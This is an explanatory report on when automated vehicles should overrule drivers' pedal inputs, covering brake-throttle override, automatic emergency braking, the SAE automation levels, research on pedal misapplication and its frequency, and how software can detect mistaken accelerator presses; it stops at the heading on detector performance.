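# When automated vehicles should overrule a driver's emergency pedal inputs

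## How cars rank the driver's pedals against automation

For most of the car's history, the accelerator and brake pedals worked their machinery directly, through a cable or a column of fluid. Some cars on sale today can ignore an accelerator press that their software classifies as a mistake, and most can brake when the driver has not touched the brake pedal. Both features prevent crashes, but they can also put the occupants in new danger when the software is wrong about the driver or the road, for example by cutting power halfway across a junction or braking hard on a clear highway.

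In this report, a car *overrules* its driver when it blocks, limits or replaces a pedal input. A driver *overrides* the car when a pedal press cancels something the car is doing by itself. Industry usage is looser; for example, "brake-throttle override" lets one of the driver's pedals cancel the other.

### An electronic accelerator and a hydraulic brake

In older cars, rods, levers and cables connected the accelerator to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*, a 2012 proposal from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, describes the electronic systems that replaced them. Sensors read the pedal, a control module processes the reading, and an electric motor moves the throttle. These systems still use some springs, but the pedal is now linked to the engine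 mainly by an electronic signal.

The accelerator pedal's signal works as a request. *Drive By Wire* (Edgar, 2000) describes Bosch's ME-Motronic, an engine-management system without an accelerator cable. The control unit calculates how much torque, or turning force, the engine should produce, then opens the throttle to match. A given pedal position therefore no longer fixes the throttle opening, and software can apply the driver's request in full, limit it or ignore it. This ability was first used to handle faults. NHTSA noted that the controller can disregard the pedal if the sensor's readings fall outside their design limits, and many cars have a "limp home" mode that keeps the throttle nearly shut after a fault. An electric car has no throttle, so its software cuts the current to the motor instead.

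The brake pedal still uses an older hydraulic system. Pressing it pushes fluid through the brake lines to a caliper at each wheel, which clamps friction material against a spinning disc, as Jalopnik's *A Modern Production Car Is About To Debut Without A Hydraulic Braking* describes. A booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot. If it fails, the brakes still work, but the driver has to push much harder.

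This system also includes electronics, because a car that brakes by itself needs pumps and valves to build pressure when no one presses the pedal. In some recent designs, valves cut the pedal off from the calipers in normal driving, and an electronic unit supplies the pressure. If the power fails, the valves open and the driver's foot pushes the fluid again, so the hydraulic path remains as a backup. Bosch, the German parts supplier, says that current brake systems, including its own, rely on a mechanical connection to the pedal if there is a fault.

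A few manufacturers have begun to remove the physical connection between the brake pedal and the brakes. Bosch's new brake-by-wire system sends the driver's request only as an electrical signal, over duplicate lines, to two actuators that can each build hydraulic pressure at all four wheels. Bosch expects more than 5.5 million vehicles to have brake-by-wire by 2030. The Italian brake maker Brembo has started producing Sensify, a system with no hydraulic link from pedal to wheel, according to Jalopnik. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no brake fluid, lines or master cylinder. Gosselin (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab*, attributes the omission to simpler assembly.

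Tesla has also patented all-electronic brakes for cars that do have a brake pedal. 快科技's *又砍祖传配置！马斯克掀翻百年制动* (2026) reported in December that the design has a main controller, a secondary controller and a separate monitoring unit. These generate or check the braking command using signals such as the pedal's force and travel, and if one unit malfunctions, another takes over. The 2025 revision of the Model Y still has hydraulic parts and a physical backup.

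Manufacturers give practical reasons for the change, such as lower weight, more freedom in placing parts, and no fluid to replace. But it also affects how the car ranks the driver against automation. Without the fluid, the brake pedal also sends only a request, and its priority depends on how engineers write the software.

### The parts of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car, or adds to the driver's braking, when it detects an imminent collision. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that created the US standard known as FMVSS 127, breaks it into three parts:

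- *Forward collision warning* alerts the driver, usually with a sound and a light. It does not touch the brakes.
- *Crash imminent braking* applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to the warning.
- *Dynamic brake support* adds force when the driver is braking, but too weakly to avoid the crash.

The parts of an emergency braking system differ in how much they interfere with the driver's pedal inputs. A warning leaves those inputs unchanged, while brake support strengthens braking that the driver has already started. Automatic braking can contradict the driver if it starts while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. European law calls the technology an advanced emergency braking system, and the definition on EUR-Lex mentions only detecting a potential collision and activating the brakes.

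Under a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers, about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB. NHTSA still wrote a binding standard, because the commitment covered only low speeds and most deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h (25 mph). The 2024 rule required new light vehicles to comply by September 1, 2029, and gave small-volume manufacturers an extra year.

To know when to brake, an AEB system has to find an object and estimate how soon the car will reach it. Usually, a camera identifies the vehicle or pedestrian, and radar measures how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing (Mihalascu, *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*). The system divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If a car traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) is 30 meters behind a truck traveling at 5 meters per second, the closing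 speed is 15 meters per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds.

Real systems also allow for measurement errors, changes of path and the possibility that the driver is about to brake or steer away. Most warn the driver first, sometimes build up slight brake pressure to shorten the delay, and then brake. The driver's pedal inputs therefore serve both as commands and as evidence of whether the driver has seen the danger. Engineers have to calibrate the threshold for braking, because braking too late may not prevent the crash, and needless braking can surprise the driver and create a new hazard.

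### Driver assistance and automated driving

AEB acts only for a moment, but other systems drive for minutes or hours at a time. With these, how much authority a pedal press has depends on who is supposed to be driving. The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE, an engineering standards body. It defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). SAE excludes AEB from the scheme because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The levels describe features rather than cars, so one vehicle may operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next.

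The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system, or driver assistance, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stays responsible. The common example is lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) says that people using such features are driving even if their feet "are off the pedals", and that they must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems also says that drivers always remain responsible for controlling the vehicle.

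From Level 3 upward, the feature is an automated driving system, which does all the driving while engaged, at least under set conditions. According to a chart from SAE (2022), a person in the driver's seat is then not driving. The system may still prompt that person to take over at Level 3, but not at Levels 4 and 5. A local driverless taxi may have no pedals.

Pressing the brake therefore means different things under driver assistance and automated driving. Under driver assistance, it is a supervisor's correction, and a system that resisted it would prevent the driver from doing the job the rules assign. Under automated driving, the driver may be deciding to take control, reacting in alarm as a passenger would, or pressing the pedal by accident. Regulators are still deciding how to describe the driver's intervention. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a system that drives by itself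 on motorway-type roads, states in its introduction that the driver can always override the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a British proposal of May 2026 to change "override" there to "deactivate", which better describes ending the automation than correcting it and letting it continue.

### Three conflicts between driver and car

Pedal misapplication means pressing a pedal other than the intended one, usually the accelerator instead of the brake. A pedal-error system limits acceleration, or brakes, when it classifies an accelerator press as mistaken. This function is known in UN rules as acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE). The pedal sensor can give much the same reading whether the press is mistaken or deliberate. A driver who is creeping into a parking space and suddenly floors the accelerator toward a wall has probably made a mistake, but one who does so at the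 mouth of a side road may be trying to get clear of an approaching truck.

*The car brakes and the driver wants to go.* Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may have reacted to a real obstacle that the driver means to steer around, or to no danger at all. Emergency braking when no collision is imminent is called a false activation. Drivers more often speak of phantom braking, which covers any unexpected braking without visible cause, whether from AEB, cruise control or driver assistance. A driver who can see that the road is clear and that a van is close behind has good reason to want the brakes off at once.

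A frightened driver may brake hard while the automation is holding the car's speed through a gap that the sensors measure as wide enough. Braking might save a cyclist whom the sensors missed, or it might stop the car in front of faster traffic. In ordinary cars the driver's brake takes priority so routinely that few people notice the conflict. Anti-lock brakes are a partial exception, since they ease the pressure for fractions of a second to stop the wheels from locking.

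### The usual order of priority

The driver's brake pedal ranks highest. It cancels cruise control, and in almost all recent cars it also overrides the accelerator. The case for overriding the accelerator came from incidents in which that pedal jammed. In August 2009, a loaned Lexus ES350 failed to stop at the end of a highway near San Diego, and four people died. The driver had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol. Investigators found evidence that stacked floor mats had trapped the accelerator, and heat damage showed that the driver had used the brakes for some time.

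NHTSA explained in 2012 that braking may not be enough when the throttle is open, because the brakes have to work against an engine at high power. In most cars of the period, the brake booster also relied on the partial vacuum in the engine's intake. An open throttle weakens that vacuum, so a driver who pumped the pedal could quickly use up the remaining assistance.

Brake-throttle override prevents the engine from working against the brakes. The engine software checks both pedals continuously and reduces or ignores the accelerator signal when it conflicts with braking, in some cars after a delay of about a second. Many versions make an exception for deliberate two-footed driving, so even this simplest part of the ranking requires the software to infer what the driver intends. If the car is moving very slowly and the driver presses the brake before the accelerator, as people do when positioning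 a trailer, the software may accept both inputs.

In American cars, the brake's priority over the accelerator is an industry practice that NHTSA never made compulsory. When NHTSA withdrew its proposed requirement in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), one reason it gave was that manufacturers had voluntarily fitted the function to every light vehicle on sale in the United States by model year 2018. The function works only when someone presses the brake, so it cannot help a driver who presses only the accelerator by mistake.

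The order below the brake pedal is less fixed. Many systems let the driver override the car's automatic emergency braking by accelerating or steering, as Mihalascu notes, although the details vary by model. Under the UN regulation on emergency braking for trucks and buses, published on EUR-Lex, the driver can override the system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or an accelerator kick-down (a push of the pedal to the floor). The word "conscious" matters because a driver who is looking at a phone with a foot resting on the accelerator has not chosen to override the braking.

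Pedal-error systems reverse this part of the ranking. In the situations they cover, they treat a hard press of the accelerator as a sign of a mistake, though elsewhere it is taken as proof that the driver means it. Cruise control and driver assistance rank last when they are only holding a speed. The brake cancels them, and the driver can usually exceed the set speed for as long as they hold down the accelerator.

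Any such ranking can produce four outcomes, depending on whether the driver's input suits the situation and whether the car follows it. Stricter settings prevent some crashes by refusing mistaken inputs, but they also make the car refuse more correct ones. Drivers press the accelerator correctly far more often than by mistake, so even a low rate of wrongful refusal can add up to many cases on the road.

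| | The car obeys | The car overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **The driver is right** | A driver accelerates to join a highway, and the car supplies the power to reach the gap. | A driver accelerates to clear a junction, and the car mistakes a roadside sign for an obstacle and cuts the power in front of oncoming traffic. |
| **The driver is wrong** | A driver who is parking hits the accelerator instead of the brake, and the car surges into a shop window. | A driver who is parking makes the same mistake, and the car detects the window, cuts the power and stops short of the glass. |

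## Pressing the wrong pedal: causes and frequency

Most drivers who press the accelerator by mistake intend to brake, but their foot lands on the wrong pedal and stays there. The best-known explanation comes from Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied how people control their movements. In the 1980s, many drivers reported that their cars had accelerated at full power just after they started them and that the brakes had seemed to fail completely. In *Unintended acceleration* (1989), Schmidt reviewed the evidence on these episodes, some of which lasted 12 seconds, and found strong support for the view that the driver's right foot had been on the accelerator.

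### How the foot misses and why it stays

To brake, a driver chooses an action, and then the spinal cord and muscles carry it out. Muscle force and timing vary between attempts, so the foot's path varies slightly too. Schmidt argued that the variation is occasionally large enough to put the foot on the accelerator. His 2010 newspaper article *Braking Bad* compares the driver to a basketball player who makes 90 percent of free throws and sometimes misses the hoop. Drivers who have just climbed in and are sitting slightly askew are more likely to miss. Many of the drivers in Schmidt's 1989 review also had less experience than usual with the car they were driving, according to Human Kinetics' *The Farmers' Market*, a textbook account of the research.

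A driver who meant to brake has little reason to doubt which pedal is underfoot. When the car surges, the driver pushes the supposed brake harder, and the car goes faster still. *Cars gone wild* (Schmidt and Young, 2010) describes how this continues until the throttle is wide open and the driver is too panicked to work out what is wrong. Few people in this position switch off the ignition, shift into neutral or apply the parking brake.

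Drivers have very little time to notice that they have pressed the wrong pedal. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023), a literature review and crash analysis by the British research company TRL, describes an experiment by Gaspar and McGehee in which 32 people were parking in a driving simulator when the car accelerated by itself for four seconds. They took roughly a second to notice. Seven crashed, and all seven had pressed the brake only lightly. These drivers had not pressed the wrong pedal, so someone who has may well take longer to recover.

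Many real crashes leave little more than that second. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues (2023) calculated the time to collision at the moment of the wrong press. It was less than 2.0 seconds in over half of their US cases. More than a third of the drivers pressed the accelerator at least 99 percent of the way down, which fits Schmidt's account of people pressing harder and harder. More than one in eight pressed both pedals at once.

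Researchers rarely see the error happen. A later chapter by Schmidt, also called *Unintended acceleration* (1993), describes two observed instances. Cameras have since recorded more cases, though minor ones. In a 2017 study that Ekambaram and colleagues review, Wu and others filmed the feet of 30 people driving their own cars and saw 57 pedal errors. The foot missed the pedal altogether in 33 of these and pressed the wrong one in 13. A foot that had just been on the accelerator was ten times as likely to end up badly placed on the brake.

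Professional drivers make the mistake too. Transport for London recorded 244 incidents of pedal confusion on its buses between April 2010 and January 2022, with 75 injuries.

### The 1989 government study and the shift interlock

In 1989, the US Department of Transportation published its own study of sudden acceleration, written by Pollard and Sussman. They defined the problem as unintended, high-power acceleration from a standstill or a very low speed, with an apparent loss of braking. The government concluded that pedal misapplication was the most probable cause when a vehicle showed no malfunction. It blamed the same error for most of the incidents involving the Audi 5000, the model at the center of the publicity.

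Ruling out faults is only as reliable as the search for them, but the shift interlock soon provided a more direct test. Audi introduced this device, which holds the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake, and CNNMoney's *Hit the brakes! Drivers hit the gas instead* (2011) describes it as universal on new cars. The interlock does not repair the engine or its electronics, so a hidden defect there should have kept causing surges. But Schmidt and Young report that start-up incidents fell by about 60 percent. Publicity was fading over the same years, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a widespread electronic fault.

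An interlock can't prevent pedal errors once the car is in gear. Schmidt and Young searched more than a million North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 to see how often drivers hit the wrong pedal later in a journey. They found 3,740 crashes clearly linked to pedal error in the police narratives, and over 92 percent of these happened during driving rather than parking. Most of the drivers were not in a hurry. When the car was stopped, the usual error was a foot slipping off the brake (604 of 673 crashes). During turns, more drivers hit the wrong pedal outright (134) than slipped (97), perhaps because turning the upper body throws off the foot's aim.

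A separate search found only 39 crashes that fitted the government's start-up definition. Schmidt and Young concluded that about 99 percent of pedal errors occur after start-up, but their method exaggerates the contrast. The first search depended largely on drivers who admitted the error, while the second covered only start-up crashes in which the driver denied it. Both would have missed drivers who were already under way and blamed the car.

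### The Toyota inquiries

Reports of runaway cars surged again in 2009 and 2010, this time mostly about Toyotas. The Lexus crash near San Diego had already shown that a floor mat could trap an accelerator. NHTSA brought in NASA engineers to examine whether the electronic throttle could also open by itself. According to Ekambaram and colleagues, the ten-month inquiry identified two mechanical defects: sticking accelerator pedals and pedals trapped under mats. NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. After reviewing the cars' event data recorders, investigators attributed most of the incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

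Recorder data can separate these explanations because each should produce different readings. If a mat traps the accelerator and the driver brakes, the recorder should show both pedals in use. If the throttle opens by itself, engine speed should rise without a matching accelerator reading. If the driver presses the accelerator by mistake, the accelerator reading rises and the brake signal stays off, even though the driver remembers braking.

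The hardest case is a faulty accelerator sensor, which could record a press that never happened. But a driver who was pressing the brake hard should still have triggered the brake switch, so the missing brake signal is stronger evidence of pedal error than the accelerator reading alone.

Neither inquiry could rule out a rare fault that left no trace. NASA's engineers cautioned that failing to find a fault did not prove the electronics were sound. Recorders also cover only a few seconds, and some cars have no readable recorder.

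NHTSA's defects office had for years used criteria from the 1989 study to sort complaints by features it associated with pedal misapplication, according to a National Academies committee that reviewed the practice after the Toyota affair. Sorting saved effort, but it would have made investigators less likely to look closely at a real defect that produced the same features.

Some cars surged even after their owners had taken them in for the floor-mat recall. In the panel paper *Unintended acceleration*, Mortimer, Casey, Schmidt and colleagues took this as a sign that floor mats were not the only cause. The later surges are compatible with pedal error, but on their own they would fit an undiscovered fault equally well. Schmidt and Young went furthest, suggesting that perhaps every reported case in 2009 and 2010 was a pedal error. This is too strong, because their own paper accepts that stuck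 pedals and floor mats could explain a few cases, and investigators had physical evidence of a trapped pedal in San Diego.

CNNMoney reported that NASA's engineers also listed features of modern cars that make pedal mix-ups more likely or harder to recover from. One was that cars had become quieter, so the driver gets no audible warning that the engine is racing.

A 2024 crash in South Korea shows how useful a complete recording can be. On July 1, a car drove into a crowd near Seoul City Hall, killing nine people. The 68-year-old driver said the car had accelerated by itself and the brake pedal had gone hard. Lim (2025), in *Acceleration Control Pedal Error (ACPE) Cases in South Korea*, reports that the recorder showed no braking for about five seconds before the crash. It also showed the driver repeatedly pressing and releasing the accelerator, which would not happen if the pedal were trapped.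 The National Forensic Service found no mechanical defect in the accelerator or brakes.

### How often it happens

Researchers count wrong-pedal presses only when they lead to a crash that a police officer, insurer or forensic examiner attributes to the mistake, and each of these sources misses different cases.

Ekambaram and colleagues summarize a 2021 study led by Smith that searched written descriptions of US crashes for pedal errors. A national sample from 2005 to 2007 contained 33 pedal-error crashes, equivalent to 1,944 a year, or 0.22 percent of crashes. In North Carolina, the search found 3,274 between January 2014 and May 2020, or 0.18 percent of crashes. NHTSA published a national estimate of about 16,000 a year in 2015.

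All these figures are probably too low. North Carolina's database leaves out crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, and the national sample left out parking-lot crashes that needed no ambulance. A crash is also counted as a pedal error only if the driver recognizes and admits the mistake or an officer infers it. Smith and colleagues found a frequency substantially higher than 0.2 percent when they used recorder data, which do not depend on anyone's memory.

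Japanese police record mistaking the accelerator for the brake as a specific cause, so researchers there do not have to search crash narratives for it. Honda's *SJクイズ* (2024), a road-safety quiz, reports 9,736 such crashes from 2018 to 2020 in which a passenger-car driver was mainly at fault, or about 3,200 a year. The Japanese government's 2024 white paper on traffic safety gives figures by age that add up to 536 fatal pedal-error crashes between 2013 and 2023, which is about 49 a year and 1.6 percent of fatal crashes. The recorded cause still depends on the officer's judgment and on what the driver says.

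In Britain, Ekambaram and colleagues searched a database of crashes that specialist teams investigated in depth between 2012 and 2023. They found pedal misapplication in 43 of 2,321 cases, or 2 percent. This share is not comparable with the American one, which is a tenth as large, because the British teams investigate only about 200 crashes a year and favor those that cause injury on public roads.

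In the British cases, the cars traveled an average of 23 meters after the error and hit something at an average of 31 km/h (19 mph). Five percent of these crashes were fatal, compared with 10 percent of all crashes in the database that involved cars or vans. Both fatal cases also involved a medical episode. In one, the car covered 141 meters and reached 117 km/h (73 mph).

South Korea has three quite different counts:

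- Lim presents an insurer's records, which contain about 2,000 pedal-error crashes a year from 2019 to mid-2024.
- The National Forensic Service examined 396 suspected cases of sudden acceleration between 2021 and August 2025, Asia Business Daily reports. It attributed 340 of them (86 percent) to pedal error and confirmed no vehicle fault. The other 56 cars were too badly damaged or had no recorder data, so their cause remains unknown.
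- The insurer Samsung Fire's research institute collected 567 suspected cases from news reports between 2021 and 2025. The annual number rose from 66 to 153 and deaths from 15 to 51, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pedal Misapplication Accidents Surge 2.3 Times in Five Years*.

The rise in the news count may overstate the trend, since journalists had more reason to report such crashes after the one at Seoul City Hall. The insurer's annual totals in Lim's presentation were fairly flat between 2020 and 2023, at just over 2,000.

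The forensic figure has a different bias because it describes disputed cases that reached an examiner. It shows how often claims of sudden acceleration fail, but is little help in estimating how often drivers press the wrong pedal. Korean investigators have also begun to use video. Asia News Network's *Are pedal cams the answer to Korea's sudden acceleration disputes?* reports that the national transport safety agency presented a UN meeting with an analysis of pedal-camera footage from a Seoul taxi crash in which the driver had claimed unintended acceleration.

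Parking's apparent share of these crashes also depends on how they are counted. Parking accounts for 7.5 percent of the crashes in Schmidt and Young's police reports, 28 percent of the British cases and 48 percent of the Korean insurance records. Insurers receive claims for minor collisions in car parks that police never hear about. Schmidt and Young also classed a car as driving if it was still on its way to a parking space, and they admitted that some of those crashes could have been classed as parking.

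### Older drivers and the "eight times" figure

UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* stated that older drivers in Japan were eight times more likely to press the wrong pedal than other generations. The article covered a UN working party's adoption of rules for pedal-error systems, which Japan had proposed. Japan's expert told a UN session in 2022 that drivers aged 75 and over were statistically more often involved in pedal-error crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022).

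The number probably comes from Japan's data on fatal crashes. In the white paper's figures for 2013 to 2023, pedal error caused 297 of the 4,569 fatal crashes by drivers aged 75 or over, or 6.5 percent. Among younger drivers, it caused 239 of 28,369, or 0.84 percent. The first share is 7.7 times the second. But this ratio compares shares of fatal crashes, not how likely drivers in each group are to press the wrong pedal.

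Dividing the number of crashes by the number of licensed drivers gives something closer to a rate. The white paper's licence figures allow this for both fatal crashes and the wider count that Honda quotes, in which 2,080 of the 9,736 crashes are attributed to drivers aged 75 or over.

| Japanese measure | Aged 75 or over | Under 75 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal error as a share of fatal crashes, 2013–2023 | 6.5% | 0.84% | 7.7 |
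| Fatal pedal-error crashes per million licence holders per year, 2013–2023 | 4.8 | 0.28 | about 17 |
| All recorded pedal-error crashes per million licence holders per year, 2018–2020 (passenger cars) | 120 | 33 | about 3.6 |

So the older group has between three and four times as many recorded pedal-error crashes per licence, and the ratio is much higher for fatal crashes. Licences are still an imperfect measure of exposure, because many older people drive less.

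*Macro Data Analysis on Situations Under Which Pedal Misapplication Accidents Occur* (Kato, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2023) compared pedal-error crashes with a different baseline, the number of times drivers of each age were the second party in a rear-end collision. The second party is usually the driver hit from behind, and being hit depends mostly on being on the road, so these drivers represent traffic as a whole. Drivers over 75 were still particularly likely to have pedal-error crashes.

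The rate of wrong-pedal crashes has a second peak among young drivers, which a comparison of drivers above and below 75 hides. Police in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, calculated rates per 100,000 licence holders from crashes between 2013 and 2022. The newest drivers had about 1.7 times the rate of people in their nineties, and the rate was lowest from the forties to the early fifties. Claims Journal (2012) reported that NHTSA's 2012 study of more than 2,400 North Carolina crashes also found that drivers under 20 and over 76 were overrepresented.

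Drivers aged 70 or over caused 30 percent of the 1,195 pedal-error crashes in Tokyo from 2018 to 2022, but half of the 64 that killed or seriously injured someone, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *STOP！「ペダル踏み間違い事故」*. The police suggest that older people have more trouble correcting the mistake.

In *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* (2020), 40 younger and 40 older adults had to stop a simulated car that sometimes sped up when they pressed the brake. Both groups made the first press equally quickly, but the older adults took longer to lift their foot and press the other pedal. In a 2008 simulator study by Freund and others, about 70 percent of the older drivers who made a pedal error said aloud, with their foot on the accelerator, that they could not slow the car.

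Slow correction is probably not the whole explanation, because older occupants are also more likely to die in a crash of a given force. The Japanese totals do not separate the two effects. News coverage also exaggerates the link with age. Herald Business reports that 400 of the 567 drivers in the Korean news sample (71 percent) were 60 or over, whereas people over 60 make up only 39 percent of the insurer's cases in which the age is known.

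Women are also overrepresented. They made up nearly two-thirds of the drivers in NHTSA's 2012 study, though men are about 60 percent of drivers in crashes generally. Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a critic of the agency's work on unintended acceleration, objected that the study relied on raw numbers with few controls. Women might park more often in the places where these crashes happen. Height could also explain the difference, since shorter drivers may fit the pedals less well, but the available data do not separate the effects of height and sex.

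### Automatic gearboxes and the "seven out of eight" figure

UN News also reported that seven out of eight pedal-misapplication episodes in British data involved automatic cars, and gave this as a reason for applying the UN rules only to automatics. The figure comes from the TRL study, but it covers only the eight of the 43 cases in which the driver had selected the wrong gear, for example Drive instead of Reverse, and then kept accelerating in the wrong direction. Ekambaram and colleagues state that pedal confusion did not directly cause these collisions.

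In all, 33 of the 43 cases (77 percent) involved automatics. Of the 29 drivers who pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake, 25 were in automatics, which is close to seven in eight. The UN's figure is therefore roughly right for the error that matters most here, although it is based on the wrong cases.

Automatics made up only 24 percent of the cars and vans in the whole database. Relative to their numbers, they appear among the pedal-error cases about ten times as often as manuals. The sample includes only ten manuals, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. The comparison also doesn't account for the driver's age. If older people in Britain are more likely to choose automatics, some of the apparent effect of the gearbox is due to age.

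A real effect is still plausible. Drivers of manual cars usually press the clutch as they come to a stop, which disconnects the engine from the wheels, so pressing the accelerator by mistake may only rev the engine. One researcher cited by Ekambaram and colleagues has suggested that using a clutch may also encourage people to sit squarely in front of the pedals.

Studies from other countries add little. A Japanese paper found no manual cars among about 6,900 pedal-error cases but did not say what share of cars on the road were manuals, and most American studies cover almost only automatics. Electric cars rarely have a clutch and can accelerate very quickly, which could make the error more common or more harmful, but the British sample included only three electric or hybrid vehicles.

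## How a car can tell a mistaken press from a deliberate one

The pedal sensor alone cannot distinguish a mistaken press from a deliberate one, so software has to infer the driver's intention from indirect evidence and can only estimate the probability of a mistake. A signal is useful if it occurs more often in mistaken presses than in deliberate ones. A floored accelerator is weak evidence on a highway on-ramp, for example, because drivers floor the pedal there on purpose.

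### How far and how fast the pedal moves

Many detectors assume that because people brake hard in an emergency, a driver who hits the accelerator by mistake will press it hard too. Smith and colleagues used this assumption to identify likely errors in crash recorder data, and found them in 4.3 percent of crashes, but the data could not confirm what the drivers had intended. In the Virginia Tech thesis *Pedal Misapplication*, Smith (2022) checked the method against video of volunteers' everyday driving from a US study.

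The thesis measures the pedal's position, as a percentage of its full travel, and its application rate, which is how quickly that percentage rises. A pedal that goes from untouched to halfway down in half a second has a rate of 100 percent per second. Among 1,143 crashes with usable data, Smith confirmed 13 pedal errors on video. Their median peak rate was about 114 percent per second, compared with about 10 for all the crashes.

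Pedal depth was less distinctive, since only two of the 13 drivers pressed the accelerator to the floor. One older driver pulling into a parking space pressed it a little over 60 percent of the way, drove over the curb, pressed again to 40 percent and reached for the ignition. This driver never touched the brake before the crash, and a detector triggered only by a floored accelerator would not have responded.

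Natsume (2025), in *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication*, tested whether drivers move the two pedals differently. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that repeatedly sped up and slowed down, on urban roads and highways, while the study measured how fast each pedal moved and how fast the force on it built up. Drivers operated the brake faster than the accelerator, and the difference was statistically significant. Natsume proposes using this difference to detect pedal errors at ordinary driving speeds, since current systems work only when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. To avoid false activation, the detection thresholds would also depend on the car's speed and its speed relative to the car ahead, and machine learning might be used to set them.

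That result supports the assumption behind the detectors, but it comes from ordinary braking and acceleration. A car has to distinguish a panicked press of the wrong pedal from a determined press of the right one, and following another car in a simulator provides few examples of either. Two groups of presses can also differ significantly and still overlap heavily.

A device that relies on pedal speed alone can miss mistaken presses when the driver presses gently. *Research on the Evaluation of Pedal Misapplication Prevention Device* (Kai, Oikawa and Hirose, 2023) describes an earlier simulator experiment with a device that checked pedal speed every 0.05 seconds and suppressed acceleration above a threshold. The device responded to about 81 percent of staged errors in which the driver pressed quickly or all the way down, but only 25 percent of those in which the driver pressed the accelerator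 at the speed of normal braking. So it would miss most errors by someone who is rolling gently into a parking space and thinks they are slowing down.

The device never activated unnecessarily in simulated city driving. But it suppressed half of the abrupt presses when drivers were starting or speeding up again, and about 45 percent of abrupt presses on the highway. Because it used no other evidence, it would presumably have suppressed the press of a driver who stamped on the accelerator to merge about as often. All the participants were young adults.

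### Evidence from the rest of the car

Speed is probably the most useful addition. In all 13 errors that Smith confirmed, the car was going slower than 11 km/h (7 mph) when the driver pressed the wrong pedal. A hard press also changes a slow car's speed more than a fast car's, and places where people drive slowly have little room for that change. Toyota's system works up to about 30 km/h (19 mph), according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Readies New Tech to Prevent Unintended Acceleration*, so it doesn't interfere with most overtaking and highway merging.

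The driver's pedal use just before the press is harder to interpret. A driver who moves from the brake to the accelerator may be setting off normally, but in the police reports Schmidt and Young studied, most errors in stopped cars began with a foot slipping off the brake. Pressing both pedals is also ambiguous. Three of the 11 drivers in Smith's confirmed cases with brake data did so, but so do people who deliberately drive with two feet.

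Gear, steering and indicators offer weaker clues. Drivers seldom need full power in reverse. A steady turn of the wheel with the indicator on suggests a planned maneuver, while erratic steering can be a sign of panic.

An obstacle ahead makes a deliberate hard press on the accelerator less likely, provided the sensors have detected it correctly. The obstacle also makes a mistaken press more dangerous. But a car that responds only to obstacles can't help when a driver accelerates across an open parking lot toward people beyond the sensors' range.

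Toyota (2020) developed a function to detect mistaken accelerator presses by studying crashes attributed to pedal error in which the driver had floored the accelerator. Its engineers compared these crashes with data from connected cars in everyday use, and removed situations in which drivers needed to accelerate hard, such as pulling away from a stop or turning right, which in Japan means crossing oncoming traffic. This gave them a pattern of abnormal accelerator use that a car can recognize without detecting an obstacle. The deliberate presses in this data came from real driving rather than a simulator, although the engineers still had to infer the drivers' intentions from the situation.

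### Deliberate presses that look like mistakes

Climbing a curb can produce nearly all the signs of a parking error. The driver eases the front wheels against the curb, finds that the car won't move, and adds power until it climbs. The car is almost stationary, the pedal is well down, and there may be a wall a few meters ahead. The best clue that the press is deliberate is probably that the driver adds power gradually, but an impatient driver may add it suddenly.

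In a hill start, the driver moves quickly from the brake to the accelerator to keep the car from rolling back, and presses harder than on flat ground. On a steep driveway, the driver may do this with a garage door ahead. A driver merging from a standstill may floor the accelerator as abruptly as someone who is panicking. The indicator and steering should show that the driver is merging, although some drivers don't signal.

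Designers can protect these maneuvers by switching the detector off whenever there are signs of them, but it will then miss some errors. Smith tested 137 versions of a theoretical system in computer simulations that combined 22 reconstructed crashes with the pedal movements from the 13 filmed crashes. Every version stayed off on uphill roads and when the driver was signaling a turn. Even the most sensitive versions activated in only 28.9 percent of the simulated errors. All 13 pedal movements were fast enough to trigger those versions, so the misses came from the exclusions for hills, turn signals and recent braking.

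Stricter pedal thresholds reduced detection further. Versions that required the pedal to be at least 70 percent down and moving at least 100 percent per second activated in under 11 percent of cases. Versions that required 250 percent per second never activated. Three of the recorded drivers reached that rate, but only at the moment of impact.

Smith's videos also contained many presses that were deliberate but wrong. Some drivers were waiting behind another car, saw traffic in the next lane begin to move, and accelerated without looking ahead. Others looked over their shoulder for cross traffic, assumed the car in front had gone, and hit it. Smith correctly excluded these cases from the pedal errors, but a car that overrode the press would still have prevented a crash. The driver's intention matters mainly as evidence of whether obeying the pedal will do harm, so when a stationary car is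 directly ahead, the software may not need to determine what the driver intended.

### How well detectors perform

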